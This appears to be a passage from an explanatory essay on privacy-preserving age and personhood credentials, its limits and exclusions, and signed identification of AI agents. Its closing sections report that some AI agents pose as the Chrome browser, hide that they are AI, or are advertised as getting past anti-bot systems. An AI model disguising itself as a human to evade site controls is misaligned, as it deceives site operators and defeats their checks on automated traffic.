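A site could learn a member's exact date of birth by asking repeated questions, even if each valid proof revealed only one bit. Suppose a wallet let each site choose the cut-off date for an age check. Each yes-or-no answer could halve the range of possible birth dates. A century has about 36,500 days, which is fewer than 2¹⁶ (65,536), so 16 questions would be enough. A wallet can prevent this by answering only for a few fixed ages, but the cryptography doesn't require that limit, so someone has to write and enforce it.

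A pure personhood credential can leak less, because it shows only that the holder is a person. But a site can still demand a phone number and an email address as well. EFF therefore wants legal limits on what verifiers may request, which many places lack.

EFF went further in a 2026 follow-up, arguing that the issuer could track every use of a credential. This is true of designs in which the wallet or the site contacts the issuer each time the credential is presented, but not of the proofs described earlier, which leave the issuer with nothing to match. Iain Corby, who directs the trade association for age-checking companies, replied that EFF was blaming the technology for bad ways of building it: "A badly baked cake does not mean its ingredients are defective." He recommends independent audits against two new ISO standards, one for age checks and one for zero-knowledge proofs.

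Corby's members sell these checks, but he is right on the narrow technical question. His answer doesn't resolve EFF's other objection, that a government could press an issuer to cut somebody off. Unlinkability prevents an issuer from seeing where people go, but not from refusing them a credential. *Clear Human Web* concedes this about its own proposal, which relies on the identity record in the European wallet. If a state revokes that record, its holder can't get new tokens. The old ones work until the current period ends, and then the holder loses access to every participating site at once, whereas a ban by a platform applies only to that platform.

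### People without a credential, and people with two names

The same proposal shuts out people from outside the EU who have no wallet identity, and anyone who lacks a suitable phone. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi argue in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that any credential that relies on a central authority risks excluding people and creating new points of control. EFF adds that even people who have identity documents can be left without a current one, because licences expire, addresses change and replacements take time. A person between documents can usually still buy groceries, but if websites required a credential, they might be unable to read the news or look for a job.

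Optional checks can also discourage speech. Reddit treats reports from other users as one sign that an account may be a bot, and PPC Land describes the worry that people will report users they disagree with to trigger a demand for verification. Verification might reveal nothing about the person reported, but some people would leave rather than comply.

A strict limit of one account per person would also end a common and harmless habit. Someone who posts about football under a name their friends know may open a second account to ask about an abusive marriage or a frightening diagnosis. With one pseudonym per site, they have to ask under the football name or not at all. Cryptography allows a compromise:

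pseudonym = F(secret key, service name, i)

If the wallet proves that i is 1, 2 or 3, each person gets three pseudonyms that nobody can link to each other. An attacker also gets three, so a $30 credential costs $10 per account. On the figures above, that is still more than 100 times the price of a Meta verification. Most forums would probably find this tradeoff worthwhile, but it would be unsuitable for a vote, because one person could vote three times.

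### Name tags for bots

Some of these objections would disappear if sites identified the machines and left the people alone. Reddit labels accounts that run permitted automation as "[App]" once their developers have registered them. For visiting agents, engineers at Cloudflare and Google are writing a common standard, which Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out in a September draft:

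1. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The signature covers the name of the site and that web address, and carries a creation time and an expiry time, ideally no more than 24 hours apart.
3. The site fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature.
4. The site admits, slows or blocks the agent according to its own policy.

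Identifying agents by a published key improves on the older methods. Any program can claim to be a well-known agent by copying the name that agent sends. A block of dedicated network addresses is expensive, but a small developer can publish a key for almost nothing.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key listed at that address signed the message, not that the operator is honest. If sites block one address, the operator can switch to a new one, and the draft includes no defence against this because it is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised". The simplest form of signature names the site but not the page, so anyone who intercepts a request can reuse the signature elsewhere on that site until it expires. The draft also states that it doesn't authenticate human users.

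Few AI agents have voluntarily identified themselves so far. Among the 30 that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the agents, the developers had documented no default practice of disclosing that the agent was AI, and six agents deliberately presented themselves as the Chrome browser on a home or local connection. BrowserUse advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that voluntary signing doesn't work against agents that don't identify themselves.

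Sites give agent operators little reason to identify themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites mostly refuse agents, through rules that a few large intermediaries enforce for many sites. The study recommends signed requests so that honest operators can prove who they are, but an operator that expects to be refused is better off not signing. Sites could encourage signing by giving signed agents slower but dependable access. That would suit a shopping assistant or a search engine, but a spammer would still gain more by posing as a person.
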